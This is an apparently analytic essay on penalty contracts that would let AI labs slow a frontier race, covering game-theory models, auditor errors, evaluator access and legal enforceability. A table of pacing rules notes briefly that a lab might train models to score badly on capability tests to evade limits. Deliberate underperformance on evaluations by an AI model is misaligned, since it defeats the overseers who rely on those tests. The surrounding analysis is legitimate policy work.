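The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the risk was low, most players refused to commit and developed unsafely. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common players were those who committed, kept their word and punished those who broke theirs. At higher risks, most players developed safely without committing. Voluntary commitments therefore increased safety where it was needed without discouraging fast development where the risk was low, whereas blanket punishment of unsafe development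 sometimes did discourage fast development there. If punishers lost a lot by punishing, though, some players committed and then cheated.

These results support letting labs choose whether to sign, but they depend on each race having only two developers. If one refuses, the other has nobody left to make a pact with, so its best choice is to race, and its threat to do so is credible. If there were three labs and one refused, the other two could still make a pact with each other, which would be better for them than racing. The model also has a disaster destroy only the unsafe developer's gains, so a lab that refuses does not endanger anyone else. Han and colleagues leave commitments among more than two developers to future work.

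### Developers outside the agreement

Some developers may be unable to sign even if they want to. A Chinese lab would probably need its government's approval to sign a contract that an American court could enforce. A unanimity clause that named Chinese labs would therefore give Beijing a veto over a slowdown in the United States. The labs could avoid this by naming only companies that might realistically sign, but everyone else would then be free to race.

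Amodei accepts that this restricts his plan. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he warns that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Suppose the signatories are six months ahead of an outsider and slow to half speed, while the outsider continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after 12 months, when the signatories have made six months of progress instead of 12. The pact has therefore delayed the frontier by six months, which is the size of the lead. A stricter speed limit would produce the same six-month delay, only sooner.

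The limit is much looser if the outsider is slower. Let *L* be the lead in months of full-speed progress, *g* the signatories' speed under the agreement and *v* the outsider's speed, both as fractions of full speed. When the outsider catches up, the pact has delayed the frontier by

*L*(1 − *g*)/(*v* − *g*).

If the outsider can reach only 60 percent of full speed, the delay rises from six to 30 months. If it is no faster than the signatories under their agreement, it never catches up.

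Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. He expects this advantage to turn increasingly into speed as AI does more of the research, so pacing might slow the United States little or not at all overall. He also considers how this could go wrong, for example if export controls on chips fail or if China pools its computing power and the United States cannot.

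The evidence on how fast Chinese labs can advance is mixed. A 2026 policy paper by Anthropic describes the democracies' lead over China in computing power as substantial. According to The Decoder, it cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would have only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier, partly, in Anthropic's view, by smuggling chips and using American computing power in foreign data centres. If so, counting only Chinese-made chips will underestimate how fast a lab outside the agreement can move.

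An outsider that is still behind may not be very dangerous. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the risk of disaster depends only on the most advanced firm's capability, so a follower can race without adding to the risk. This leaves out the possibility that a careless follower causes a disaster with a less capable system. When the risk is high enough in the model, the leader is willing to advance to a chosen point and then wait until either safety or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

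New companies raise a similar problem, since a contract cannot name a lab that does not exist yet. Researchers who dislike the speed limit could leave a signatory and start their own lab. A signatory could also move its fastest work to a company that had not signed, so the contract would have to treat racing by any company a signatory controls as racing by the signatory.

Governments may have to bring in labs that won't sign a private contract. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. The country in the lead might be reluctant to join a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a country with an 80 percent chance of winning the AI race might gain by joining, if it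 thinks a catastrophe is likely enough and doesn't value winning too highly. Otherwise, the country behind could offer concessions, which would be a kind of side payment.

### An exit clause

Labs might be more willing to sign if the contract ended once an outsider caught up. Such an exit clause would reassure a lab, or its government, that the lab would not have to keep limiting its pace while a Chinese competitor overtook it.

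In the three-lab example, the signatories would not want to use this clause. If the third lab is an outsider that has caught up and is racing, the two signatories get 6 each if they keep pacing and 5 each if they leave the pact to race. The case for an exit clause therefore depends on an outsider's lead being worse than these payoffs imply, for instance because it threatens national security. An automatic exit might also deter an outsider, which would get 5 instead of 13 once all three labs raced. But the outsider could stay just below the level that triggers the exit.

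That level would be hard to define. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a leader in AI must be ahead on, by how much and for how long. A Chinese model might match the American ones at programming but not at biology, or do well on public tests and badly in practice. A lab accused of racing could then argue that the pact had already ended.

If a lab has a one-in-five chance of arguing its way out of a penalty of 9, the expected penalty is only 7.2, which is below the 8 needed to make pacing dominant. The labs would then have to raise the penalty above 10 or reduce the chance of a successful excuse to less than about 11 percent.

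A signatory could also trigger the exit clause deliberately by helping an outsider catch up. It might publish a powerful model for anyone to download, or sell the outsider chips, and then be free to race. The contract would have to not count progress that a signatory had helped an outsider make. Even if no signatory did this, labs that expected the pact to end soon would have a reason to stockpile chips and unpublished research to use afterward.

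Exit can be a useful response when a member cheats. In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) describe the option to leave a partnership as a threat against free-riders, and found that voluntary participation had a positive effect in a public goods experiment. But leaving in response to an outsider's progress does not punish any signatory, and it removes the penalty for all of them at once.

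The labs could instead let the speed limit rise as the outsider approached. For example, they might allow whatever speed kept the signatories six months ahead and still penalize any lab that went faster. A disputed measurement would then change the limit slightly instead of cancelling the contract. But if the outsider reached full speed, the limit would have to rise to full speed too, and the agreement would no longer slow anyone down.

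## Mistaken and missed detection of cheating

Fligler's losing contract costs nothing when every lab complies, because no lab makes the choices it penalizes. But this assumes that the auditor never mistakes pacing for racing. A real auditor would sometimes accuse a lab that had kept to the limit, and that lab would then have to burn money.

### How errors raise the penalty

Suppose an auditor catches a racing lab with probability *d* and wrongly accuses a pacing lab with probability *a*. If the penalty is *r*, a lab expects to lose *dr* by racing and *ar* by pacing, so racing adds only (*d* − *a*)*r* to its expected penalty. A lab that would gain *g* by racing will pace if

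*r* > *g*/(*d* − *a*).

Each pacing lab then expects to burn *ar*. If the auditor catches 70 percent of breaches and wrongly accuses 10 percent of compliant labs, *d* − *a* is 0.6, and the penalties in the three-lab example become:

| Purpose of the penalty | Gain from racing | Penalty must exceed | Expected cost to a pacing lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one lab from racing alone | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
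| Stop two labs from racing together | 4 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| Make pacing the dominant choice | 8 | 13.3 | 1.33 |

These errors raise every penalty by two thirds. They also mean that each extra unit of penalty lowers every compliant lab's expected payoff by 0.1. Fligler adds a margin to each penalty and treats its size as unimportant because nobody ever incurs the penalty. With this auditor, compliant labs sometimes do, so a drafter who is unsure how much the labs would gain by racing can't just pick a very large number.

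At the smallest penalty that works, the expected waste is *ga*/(*d* − *a*), which depends only on the gain and the ratio of *d* to *a*. Universal pacing is worth 10 to each lab and universal racing 5, so the contract is no longer worth signing once the expected waste reaches 5. If the auditor catches 70 percent of breaches, the waste reaches 5 at a false-alarm rate of about 44 percent for a contract that deters only lone racers, 39 percent for one that also deters pairs, and 27 percent for one that makes pacing dominant.

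Real labs might give up on a contract much sooner. A lab that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely might value universal racing at 9, so it would gain only 1 from universal pacing. It would refuse a contract if false alarms reduced its payoff by 1.33, but might accept one if they reduced it by 0.67.

The labs can reduce the waste by demanding stronger evidence. Suppose they hire two auditors and penalize a lab only if both find a breach. If the auditors' errors are independent, the detection rate falls to 49 percent and the false-alarm rate to 1 percent. The penalty that stops a pair rises from 6.7 to 8.3, but its expected cost to a compliant lab falls from 0.67 to about 0.08. A severe penalty on strong evidence therefore wastes much less than a milder one on weak evidence, as long as the labs can afford it. (Two auditors who read the same records would tend to make the same mistakes, so the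 real improvement would be smaller.)

Frequent audits make a compliant lab more likely to face a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent each month, the lab has a 21 percent chance of at least one in two years.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, face the same problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit their output but can see only the market price, not how much their rivals produce. The price may fall because a firm has cheated or because demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then limit output again. A firm that produces too much makes these periods of competition more likely, and the expected loss offsets what it would gain by cheating.

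In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Firms fight them even though they know their rivals have not cheated, because each firm would have a reason to produce more if low prices went unpunished. Similarly, if a self-penalty deterred racing completely, every finding of a breach would be a false alarm, but the labs would still have to enforce the penalty.

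The model also gives the cost of these mistakes. Compared with permanent competition, cooperation is worth

(γ − δ)/(1 − β + (β − β*ᵀ*)*F*)

to each firm. Here γ is its profit in a normal month and δ its profit in a month of price war, β is the value it puts on a dollar next month compared with a dollar now, *F* is the monthly chance of a false alarm, and a price war lasts *T* − 1 months. If β is 0.99, a 5 percent monthly chance of a year-long price war destroys 36 percent of what cooperation would otherwise be worth.

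A self-penalty should waste less than a price war because it falls only on the accused lab. The firms in the model cannot tell who might have cheated, so they respond with low prices that hurt them all. Labs could still copy one feature of the best cartel agreements, which give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. A slightly looser speed limit would reduce what a lab gains by breaking it, so a smaller penalty would be enough and each false alarm would do less harm.

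### Who should receive the money

Side payments have a clear advantage when auditors make mistakes. If every fine is split equally between the other two labs, a pacing lab expects to pay 0.1 times the fine because of false alarms and to receive the same amount from false alarms against its rivals, so its expected payoff stays at 10. With a self-penalty just large enough to stop a pair of labs from cheating, its expected payoff falls to 9.33.

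However, two labs that race together partly refund each other's fines, so the fine has to be larger. The labs could also compromise by burning half of each penalty and giving the rest to the other labs. With the same auditor, the penalties that stop a pair are:

| Share that goes to the other labs | Penalty must exceed | Expected cost to a pacing lab | Each rival's receipt from one finding |
|---|---|---|---|
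| None | 6.7 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Half | 8.9 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| All | 13.3 | 0 | 6.7 |

Paying the whole fine to rivals would give them a strong reason to exaggerate evidence of cheating. Each rival would gain 6.7 from one finding against a lab (last column), two thirds of what it gets when everyone paces. An auditor would probably depend on rivals for some of its evidence, such as complaints or tips from staff who had changed jobs.

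Economists have studied the same temptation in employers. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (Macleod, 2003) considers pay that depends on an employer's opinion of a worker, which no court can check. An employer that keeps what it deducts from a worker's pay has a reason to give bad evaluations, but it loses that reason if it must pay the deduction to a third party. The general rule, which Lang (2023) quotes from earlier work, is that the deducted money must be destroyed or go to a use that does not benefit the employer. Some of the waste from false alarms is therefore necessary to get honest evidence.

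In Macleod's best contract, pay also varies less than it would if a court could verify performance. In the extreme case, the worker loses money only after the worst possible evaluation. This fits the two-auditor calculation, where the labs did better by penalizing only the clearest breaches.

Under the same rule, a penalty could go to a recipient outside the industry, such as a medical charity. The labs would have the same incentives as if they burned the money, but the public would benefit. If each unit in the example stands for $10 billion, each compliant lab would lose an expected $6.7 billion under a contract that stops pairs, and the charity would receive an expected $20 billion in total. False alarms would be less wasteful for society, but the labs would be no better off and would still have to decide whether the contract is worth signing.

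The recipient of the penalties would benefit from guilty verdicts, so it should not choose, pay or advise the auditor. A government that investigated the labs and kept the penalties would be in much the same position as the employer. I think a charity with no role in AI is the best of these options, mainly because it is the least likely to influence the evidence.

### What counts as too fast

An auditor's error rates depend heavily on how the contract defines racing, and supporters of a slowdown have not settled on a definition. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes one supporter who has "no idea" how to measure a speed limit. Another, the policy writer Dean W. Ball, says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Under that standard, a lab could speed up considerably and still comply.

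The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests several rules that a government could impose. Labs could also write them into a contract.

| Rule | What an auditor would check | How a lab might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70 percent of computing power serves outside customers and 25 percent goes to published safety research | What the lab's chips are doing | Have a customer generate training data and send it back |
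| AI research uses only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the staff use, and for what | Describe the research as something else |
| AI research uses only models below a set test score | Test scores, including those of unreleased models | Train models to do badly on the tests |
| The lab causes no more than a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month | The estimates of several outside assessors | Put pressure on the assessors |

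The project considers a risk limit the best of these options for regulation if assessors can apply it well, because it slows a lab down only when that makes people safer. But it would be a poor basis for a self-penalty. Two competent assessors might put the same lab's risk at 0.5 and 2 percent, so the lab could not know in advance whether it was complying. A rule about computing power reduces risk more crudely, but an auditor can count chips and hours. For a contract with billions of dollars at stake, I would accept the cruder rule to get fewer false alarms.

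The computing rule also avoids a difficult judgment about what counts as safety research. The lab has to publish the code and results of work in its safety share, with limited exceptions. If it used that share for ordinary capability research, it would pay the full cost of work that benefits its competitors.

Limits based on capability are harder to enforce because nobody has a good unit of capability. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure works like a thermometer, on which one degree is always the same amount of heat. A lab's measured progress might therefore halve on one test and double on another.

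The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's time horizons, found that their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent across different ways of handling uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

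A factor of 2.3 is more than one doubling, so a contract that set a maximum time horizon might penalize a lab long before it reached the limit, or only long after. Limiting the growth rate looks safer because the estimate of that rate is stable, but that estimate comes from many models released over several years. An auditor judging one lab over a few months would have far less data.

Test scores may also be a poor guide to a lab's actual research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark trends with internal data from two labs. The tasks that the trends suggested models could finish 80 percent of the time were 33 times as long as those the models could manage at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they could manage at Google. A lab's models could therefore score above a limit while speeding up its research much less than the scores implied.

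### What evaluators can see

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outside evaluator can learn with unusually good access. A small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, training compute records, and performance data for released and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

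The uncertainty in this figure would be a serious problem for a contract. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other labs' models. If Anthropic had promised not to exceed 1.5 times its earlier pace, whether it owed a penalty could have depended on the method used.

Even a narrow disagreement over whether a lab has crossed a threshold could be worth billions. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR later calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe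 from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A graduated penalty would help because a lab slightly over the threshold would owe only a little.

METR's team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published report. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, and a safety agreement that spread research secrets might even speed up the race. But the removal means that rivals would have to take METR's word for any verdict.

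METR is at least well placed to apply one standard to several labs. It lists earlier risk-assessment pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the 2026 assessment but no payment.

The labs cooperated with all these assessments, and none stood to lose a large sum if METR found a problem. METR relied partly on what the labs told it. Its *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results of its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 were not misleading. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. In another review, METR (2026) found that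 an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

A lab facing a multibillion-dollar penalty would have much more reason to mislead its evaluators than it has under today's voluntary arrangements, so the detection rate under a contract would probably be lower. Embedded evaluators with continuous access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, should do better than a team that visits for 11 weeks. No one knows how much better, because no lab is known to have tried to hide a breach from them.

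Computing records are probably the best evidence against a lab trying to cheat. A large training run occupies many chips for a long time, so hiding one would mean falsifying records that engineers, finance staff and cloud suppliers all use. An improvement to an algorithm is much easier to hide, because a few researchers can make it with little computing power. A limit on computing power would slow such work but could not reveal it.

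Employees could fill some of this gap. The AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a lab uses its computing power, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. Under a self-penalty, though, an employee who owned shares in the lab would lose money by reporting its cheating. The contract could offer whistleblowers part of the penalty, but this would also reward false accusations.

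Secret progress before release is the hardest for outsiders to see, and the nine-month rule deals with it better than the others. If a lab could not use a new model for research until nine months after training it, it would probably release the model to customers first. Rivals could then test the same model the lab's researchers were using. An evaluator would still have to make sure that nobody was secretly using a newer one.

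### When a lab knows more than its auditor

No matter how good the monitoring is, a lab will know things about its own models that it could hide. A contract could try to make it report them honestly. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies games in which an informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision. Before the sender learns anything, either player can promise to pay the other or burn money, depending on the decision and on what later turns out to have been true. For example, a shop's refund guarantee makes the shopkeeper's advice more believable, because selling a faulty product becomes expensive.

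One of Geffner's games can describe a lab that wants an overseer to approve a new model. The model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and only the lab knows which. In each pair of numbers, the first is the lab's payoff and the second is the overseer's.

| | Overseer approves | Overseer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe model** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Dangerous model** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without promises, the lab would call every model safe, so the overseer would learn nothing from its reports. The overseer would get 2 on average by always approving and 1 by always refusing, so it would always approve, and the lab would get 4.

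Now suppose the overseer promises to burn 12 if it approves a dangerous model, and the lab promises to burn 5 in the same case. The overseer then refuses unless it has good reason to believe the lab. With a dangerous model, the lab now gets −1 from approval and 0 from refusal, so it does better to tell the truth. The overseer approves only safe models, and nobody burns anything. On average the lab gets 2 and the overseer gets 3.

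Geffner presents this game as a warning that when both sides make promises at the same time, their total payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without promises. Here it falls from 6 to 5. But that total includes only the two players' payoffs. If dangerous models also harm the public, the honest outcome may well be better.

The outcome also depends on who promises first. If the sender does, the players' total is at least what they would get from the best single decision made every time, but they may be unable to reach the most efficient outcome. If the receiver does, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but there may also be worse ones. In the game above, the worst equilibrium has a total of only 2.

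Burning is as useful as transfers for some purposes. If only the sender makes promises, and it can pick one of several at random without revealing which, burning alone can earn it as much as committing to a disclosure rule would. Being able to pay the receiver as well may earn it more, because it can then compensate the receiver for following its advice.

These results apply only loosely to a race between labs. Geffner's sender does not choose whether the model is dangerous, whereas a lab chooses whether to race. The players make their promises before the sender learns anything, but a lab would already know a lot about its own models when it signed an agreement. The game also has two players and no limit on what they can promise to pay. Most importantly, the truth always becomes known afterwards in the game. With a real dangerous model, it might become known only years later, or only through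 the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Self-imposed penalties work best when they depend on facts that someone can eventually check. For example, a lab could certify its computing records every quarter and agree to penalize itself if they proved false. An auditor would usually find it easier to prove that a record was false than that a lab had exceeded a disputed speed limit, so this penalty should produce fewer false alarms. It would also give the auditor better evidence for enforcing the speed limit.

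## Making sure the penalty is large enough and is carried out

Good evidence of a breach achieves little if the lab cannot pay the penalty, if its rivals later agree to waive it, or if a court refuses to enforce it.

### What a lab can afford to lose

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders lose at most what they invested, so any part of a penalty that exceeds the company's worth has no effect on its decisions. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

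The limit on what a lab can pay does no harm in the three-lab example as it stands. If all three labs race under a penalty of 9, each is worth 5 and cannot pay in full, so it ends up with 0 instead of −4. That is still less than the 1 it would have received by pacing.

Limited liability matters much more if racing is a gamble. Suppose a lone racer's expected payoff of 13 comes from an even chance of 26 or nothing. A lab that owes a penalty of 5 at the end can then pay only if it wins, so the penalty costs it 2.5 on average. Racing is still worth 10.5, compared with 10 for pacing. If racing gains a lab *g* more than pacing on average, and the lab will be able to pay with probability *p*, the penalty has to exceed *g*/*p*. That threshold is 6 here, and it would be 15 if the lab had the same average gain but only a one-in-five chance of winning. Bankruptcy makes it even harder to collect from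 a lab that fails, because in a liquidation US law ranks ordinary creditors' claims ahead of penalties that do not compensate anyone for a loss.

The sums involved are enormous. Suppose a lab is worth $1.4 trillion when every lab paces, the valuation that OpenAI has reportedly sought. The penalty for racing alone then has to exceed the following:

| What racing alone adds to the lab's value | Penalty as a fixed sum | Penalty as a share of the company |
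|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $140 billion | 9 percent |
| 30 percent, as in the example | $420 billion | 23 percent |
| 100 percent | $1.4 trillion | 50 percent |
| 900 percent | $12.6 trillion | 90 percent |

Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would not cover even the smallest sum in the table, and the company has promised several times that much to its computing suppliers. An insurer could guarantee a larger amount, but it would expect the lab to repay anything it paid out, so the lab's own assets would still limit the amount.

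A penalty paid in shares can be larger still. A lab could promise to issue new shares to an outside holder if it races, which would leave its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. This penalty grows with the value of the lab, so if racing makes the lab ten times as valuable, the new shares are worth ten times as much too. Cancelling some of the existing shares would not work, because the remaining shareholders would gain whatever the others lost.

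However, the same promise takes little from a lab when racing has made every lab poorer. In the three-lab example, giving up slightly more than 29 percent of the company is enough to stop two labs from racing together. But a lab that expects both rivals to race would get 1 by pacing and 5, before the penalty, by racing, so pacing is the dominant choice only if the penalty takes more than 80 percent of the company. Few owners would agree to that, so labs that staked shares would probably still need some trust in one another.

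Shares also matter less to people who care mainly about control. Because Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares, issuing ordinary shares to an outsider would make them poorer but take away little of their power. A penalty could transfer votes as well, but the labs would then have to agree on who could safely take charge of a company that had just built a dangerously advanced model.

### Taking the penalty before the race is won

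A lab that won the race outright might not care about any of these losses. If its models could do most of the world's research, it could soon replace $140 billion, and it might be able to defy anyone who tried to collect the penalty. The penalty therefore has to take effect while the lab still needs what it would lose.

Suppose it takes a year of racing to gain a lead that nobody can overcome. A lawsuit that lasts three years would come too late. If the stake were already in escrow and auditors reported every quarter, the lab could lose it after three or four months. But a lab that had lost everything it staked would have no further reason to stop. Under the contract, the lab could instead lose half the stake when auditors first found it racing and the other half if it was still racing a month later. Each half would have to exceed what the lab could still gain by continuing, so the total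 stake would be about twice as large.

It may be better to take away what the lab needs for racing. A lab that broke the agreement could have to leave its research chips idle for six months while still paying for them. This burns money in the strict sense, since the supplier receives only what it was already due and nobody else gets the chips. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026. That is small compared with the sums in the table, but six months without research might wipe out the lead a lab had gained by cheating. An auditor can also check fairly easily whether a large data centre is idle.

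The lab could also promise to delete any model it trained in breach of the agreement. US regulators have imposed this remedy in other cases. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from its users' photos. Deletion removes much of the gain from racing, so nobody has to estimate that gain first. But the researchers would still remember how they made the model, and an auditor would have to check that no copies remained.

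A lab could also forfeit a licence, but US labs do not currently need a federal licence to train a frontier model. If Congress required one, a regulator could suspend it, and the threat would work even against a lab with no money.

### Waiving the penalty afterwards

Fligler assumes that a losing contract reduces a player's payoff irrevocably, but the parties to an ordinary contract can change its terms whenever they all agree. Suppose the penalty for racing is 5, which is large enough to stop two labs from racing together if they expect it to be enforced. Two labs race anyway and get 14 each, while the third gets 1. Enforcing the contract would destroy 10 of the racing labs' combined payoff, and the third lab would receive none of it.

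| What happens to the penalties | Each racing lab gets | The pacing lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs burn the 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Each pays the third lab 0.5 to waive them | 13.5 | 2 |
| All three labs share the 10 they save equally | 12.3 | 4.3 |

All three labs prefer either waiver to burning the money. If the two labs foresee this, they will race, since even 12.3 is more than the 10 they would get by pacing. The third lab could deter them only by insisting on more than 8 of the 10 in return for a waiver.

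Before the race, the labs have no reason to cancel the contract so that two of them can break it, because their total would fall from 30 to 29. They want to cancel it only when they can no longer get the 30. A strong Nash equilibrium rules out profitable joint changes in the players' actions, but it treats the contract as fixed.

A larger penalty would help, because the racing labs would have to pay more for a waiver. If the three labs always share the savings from a waiver equally, a penalty above 12 will deter two labs from racing. But the payment for the waiver goes to a rival, so the self-penalty has become a side payment, with the usual drawbacks. For example, with a penalty above 13.5, the third lab would get more than 10 if its rivals raced and then bought a waiver, so it would want them to break the agreement.

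The third lab might refuse a waiver out of anger, or to make its next contract more believable. In the experiments on joining institutions, many people gave up money to avoid rewarding a free-rider. But a company whose rivals have just overtaken it may need the money badly, and its shareholders would probably want it to accept the waiver.

### What an outsider can add

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses a similar problem, in which partners share their firm's income but cannot prove how hard each of them has worked. Suppose each of three partners can make an effort that costs 2 and adds 3 to the firm's income. If they share the income equally, a partner who works gets back only 1 of the 3, so nobody works, even though each would gain 1 if they all did.

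Holmström showed that, under fairly general conditions, no way of dividing the whole income among the partners leads them all to work as hard as they should. The solution is for the partners to give up some of the income when the total falls short. In this example, they could agree to share the income equally if it reaches 9 and give it all to an outsider if it doesn't. If the other two work, a partner now gets 3 − 2 = 1 by working and nothing by shirking.

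The outsider keeps the partners from changing their minds. If the contract instead required them to destroy the income when one of them shirked, they would prefer to share the 6 that was left. The partner who shirked would get 2, which is more than the 1 from working, so the threat would fail. An outsider who is entitled to the 6 has no reason to give it back.

But the outsider gains from failure, as Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984). In the example, the outsider could secretly pay one partner 2 to shirk, collect the 6 and keep 4. That partner would get 2 instead of 1, and the two who had worked would each lose 2.

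A charity that received a lab's penalty could make the same kind of deal. With a penalty of 5, a lab that raced alone would end up with 8 and the charity with 5. If the charity gave back 3, the lab would have 11, more than it gets by pacing, and the charity would keep 2. Raising the penalty would not prevent this, because the charity could return more.

Such a deal would be difficult to carry out because no court would enforce it. A charity that paid in advance could not be sure that the lab would race, and a lab that raced first could not be sure of a refund. The charity's trustees would also break their legal duties by making the deal. The labs could reduce the risk further by listing a hundred charities and drawing the recipient at random after a breach, so that no single charity would have much to gain from encouraging a breach.

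### Four ways to hold the money

The labs have several ways to bring in an outsider, and each leaves somebody able to undo the penalty.

| Arrangement | Who could stop the penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The labs, if they can jointly instruct the holder | Ties up money even if nobody cheats |
| A charity with a right to sue | The charity | May settle for much less than it is owed |
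| A state agency | The government | Depends on politics |
| Automatic execution | Whoever reports the breach | Cannot reverse a mistake |

Escrow keeps a single lab from taking its money back, but an escrow agent normally follows the parties' joint instructions, so if all three labs ask for the money back, the agent will return it. To prevent this, the labs would have to give up that power when they signed and give someone outside the group the right to object.

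Telling the agent to destroy the money would also be unwise. In 1975 a Missouri appeals court blocked the demolition of a house, even though its late owner had ordered it in her will, partly because the demolition would benefit nobody. A judge might block an instruction to destroy $10 billion for the same reason.

A charity could have the right to object. American contract law lets people outside a contract sue on it if the parties intended them to benefit. By default, though, the parties can often change the contract until the beneficiary has accepted it, relied on it or sued. The labs would therefore need to state in the contract that they cannot alter the charity's rights without its consent, and have the charity accept those rights at the start.

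The charity would still have an incentive to settle. If it was owed 10 but had only a 60 percent chance of winning in court, it might accept 6. The two racing labs would then pay 3 each and keep 11, so the threat of a lawsuit would not have deterred them. With escrow, the charity is in a much stronger position because it already controls the money, and the labs have to sue to get it back.

A state agency has more power than a charity to collect a penalty, and the labs cannot waive a debt to the government. But the government may have its own reasons to let a lab race, especially if it fears that China is catching up. A lab with well-connected lobbyists may also find an agency easier to persuade than a bank that holds money under fixed instructions.

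Automatic execution leaves the least time for renegotiation. A smart contract, a program that moves digital currency when certain conditions are met, could send the stake to an address from which nobody can retrieve it. But the program cannot detect whether a lab has raced, so an auditor would have to report the breach. The labs might pressure the auditor instead of renegotiating with one another. If the auditor reported a breach by mistake, the money could not be recovered, so the contract should at least allow a short appeal before the transfer.

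The most convincing arrangement would probably combine these methods. Each lab would put its stake in an irrevocable escrow. If an independent auditor found that a lab had broken the agreement, and a brief appeal failed, the stake would go to randomly chosen charities. The labs would have to accept the cost of tying up their money.

### Penalty clauses in court

Even if nobody waives the penalty, the lab that owes it can ask a court to strike it out. American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause meant to punish a breach of contract. Under section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, the parties may fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. A clause that sets an unreasonably large sum is unenforceable as a penalty.

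The size of a self-penalty might pass this test. In the three-lab example, a lab that races alone does 4 of harm to each rival, or 8 in total, so a penalty of 5 is less than the harm. If two labs race, they do 9 of harm to the third and owe 10 between them. With a penalty of 9 each, they would owe 18, twice the harm, which would be harder to defend. It is difficult to prove how much a few months of racing harmed a rival, which should help because it gives the parties more freedom to estimate. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also presumes that such clauses are valid in commercial contracts unless the objecting party shows otherwise.

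The purpose of the clause is a bigger problem. Damages are supposed to compensate the injured party, but a self-penalty pays that party nothing. Fligler writes that the "single purpose" of a losing contract is to remove the incentive to defect, and a lab's lawyers would point out that this is close to what a court would call a penalty.

English law is more promising. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a businessman had sold a controlling stake in his advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke that promise, he lost the right to further payments, and the buyer could purchase his remaining shares at a reduced price. The UK Supreme Court upheld both terms. Its test was whether a clause imposes a burden out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed.

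That interest can go beyond compensation. In a linked case about a car park, the court upheld an £85 charge for a driver who had overstayed a free two-hour limit, although the operator had suffered no direct loss. The charge helped keep spaces available for other customers. Labs that might suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival's racing have a much stronger interest in the rival keeping its promise. They could choose English law for their contract, but an American court might still apply its own rule if it thought the choice violated a basic policy of the state concerned.

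Calling the penalty a bond would not avoid the American rule, because Section 356 also covers bonds and limits what the holder can collect to the actual loss. A builder's bond is usually enforceable because it pays for finishing the building. But if a lab forfeited a bond to nobody, there would be no such loss to justify enforcing it.

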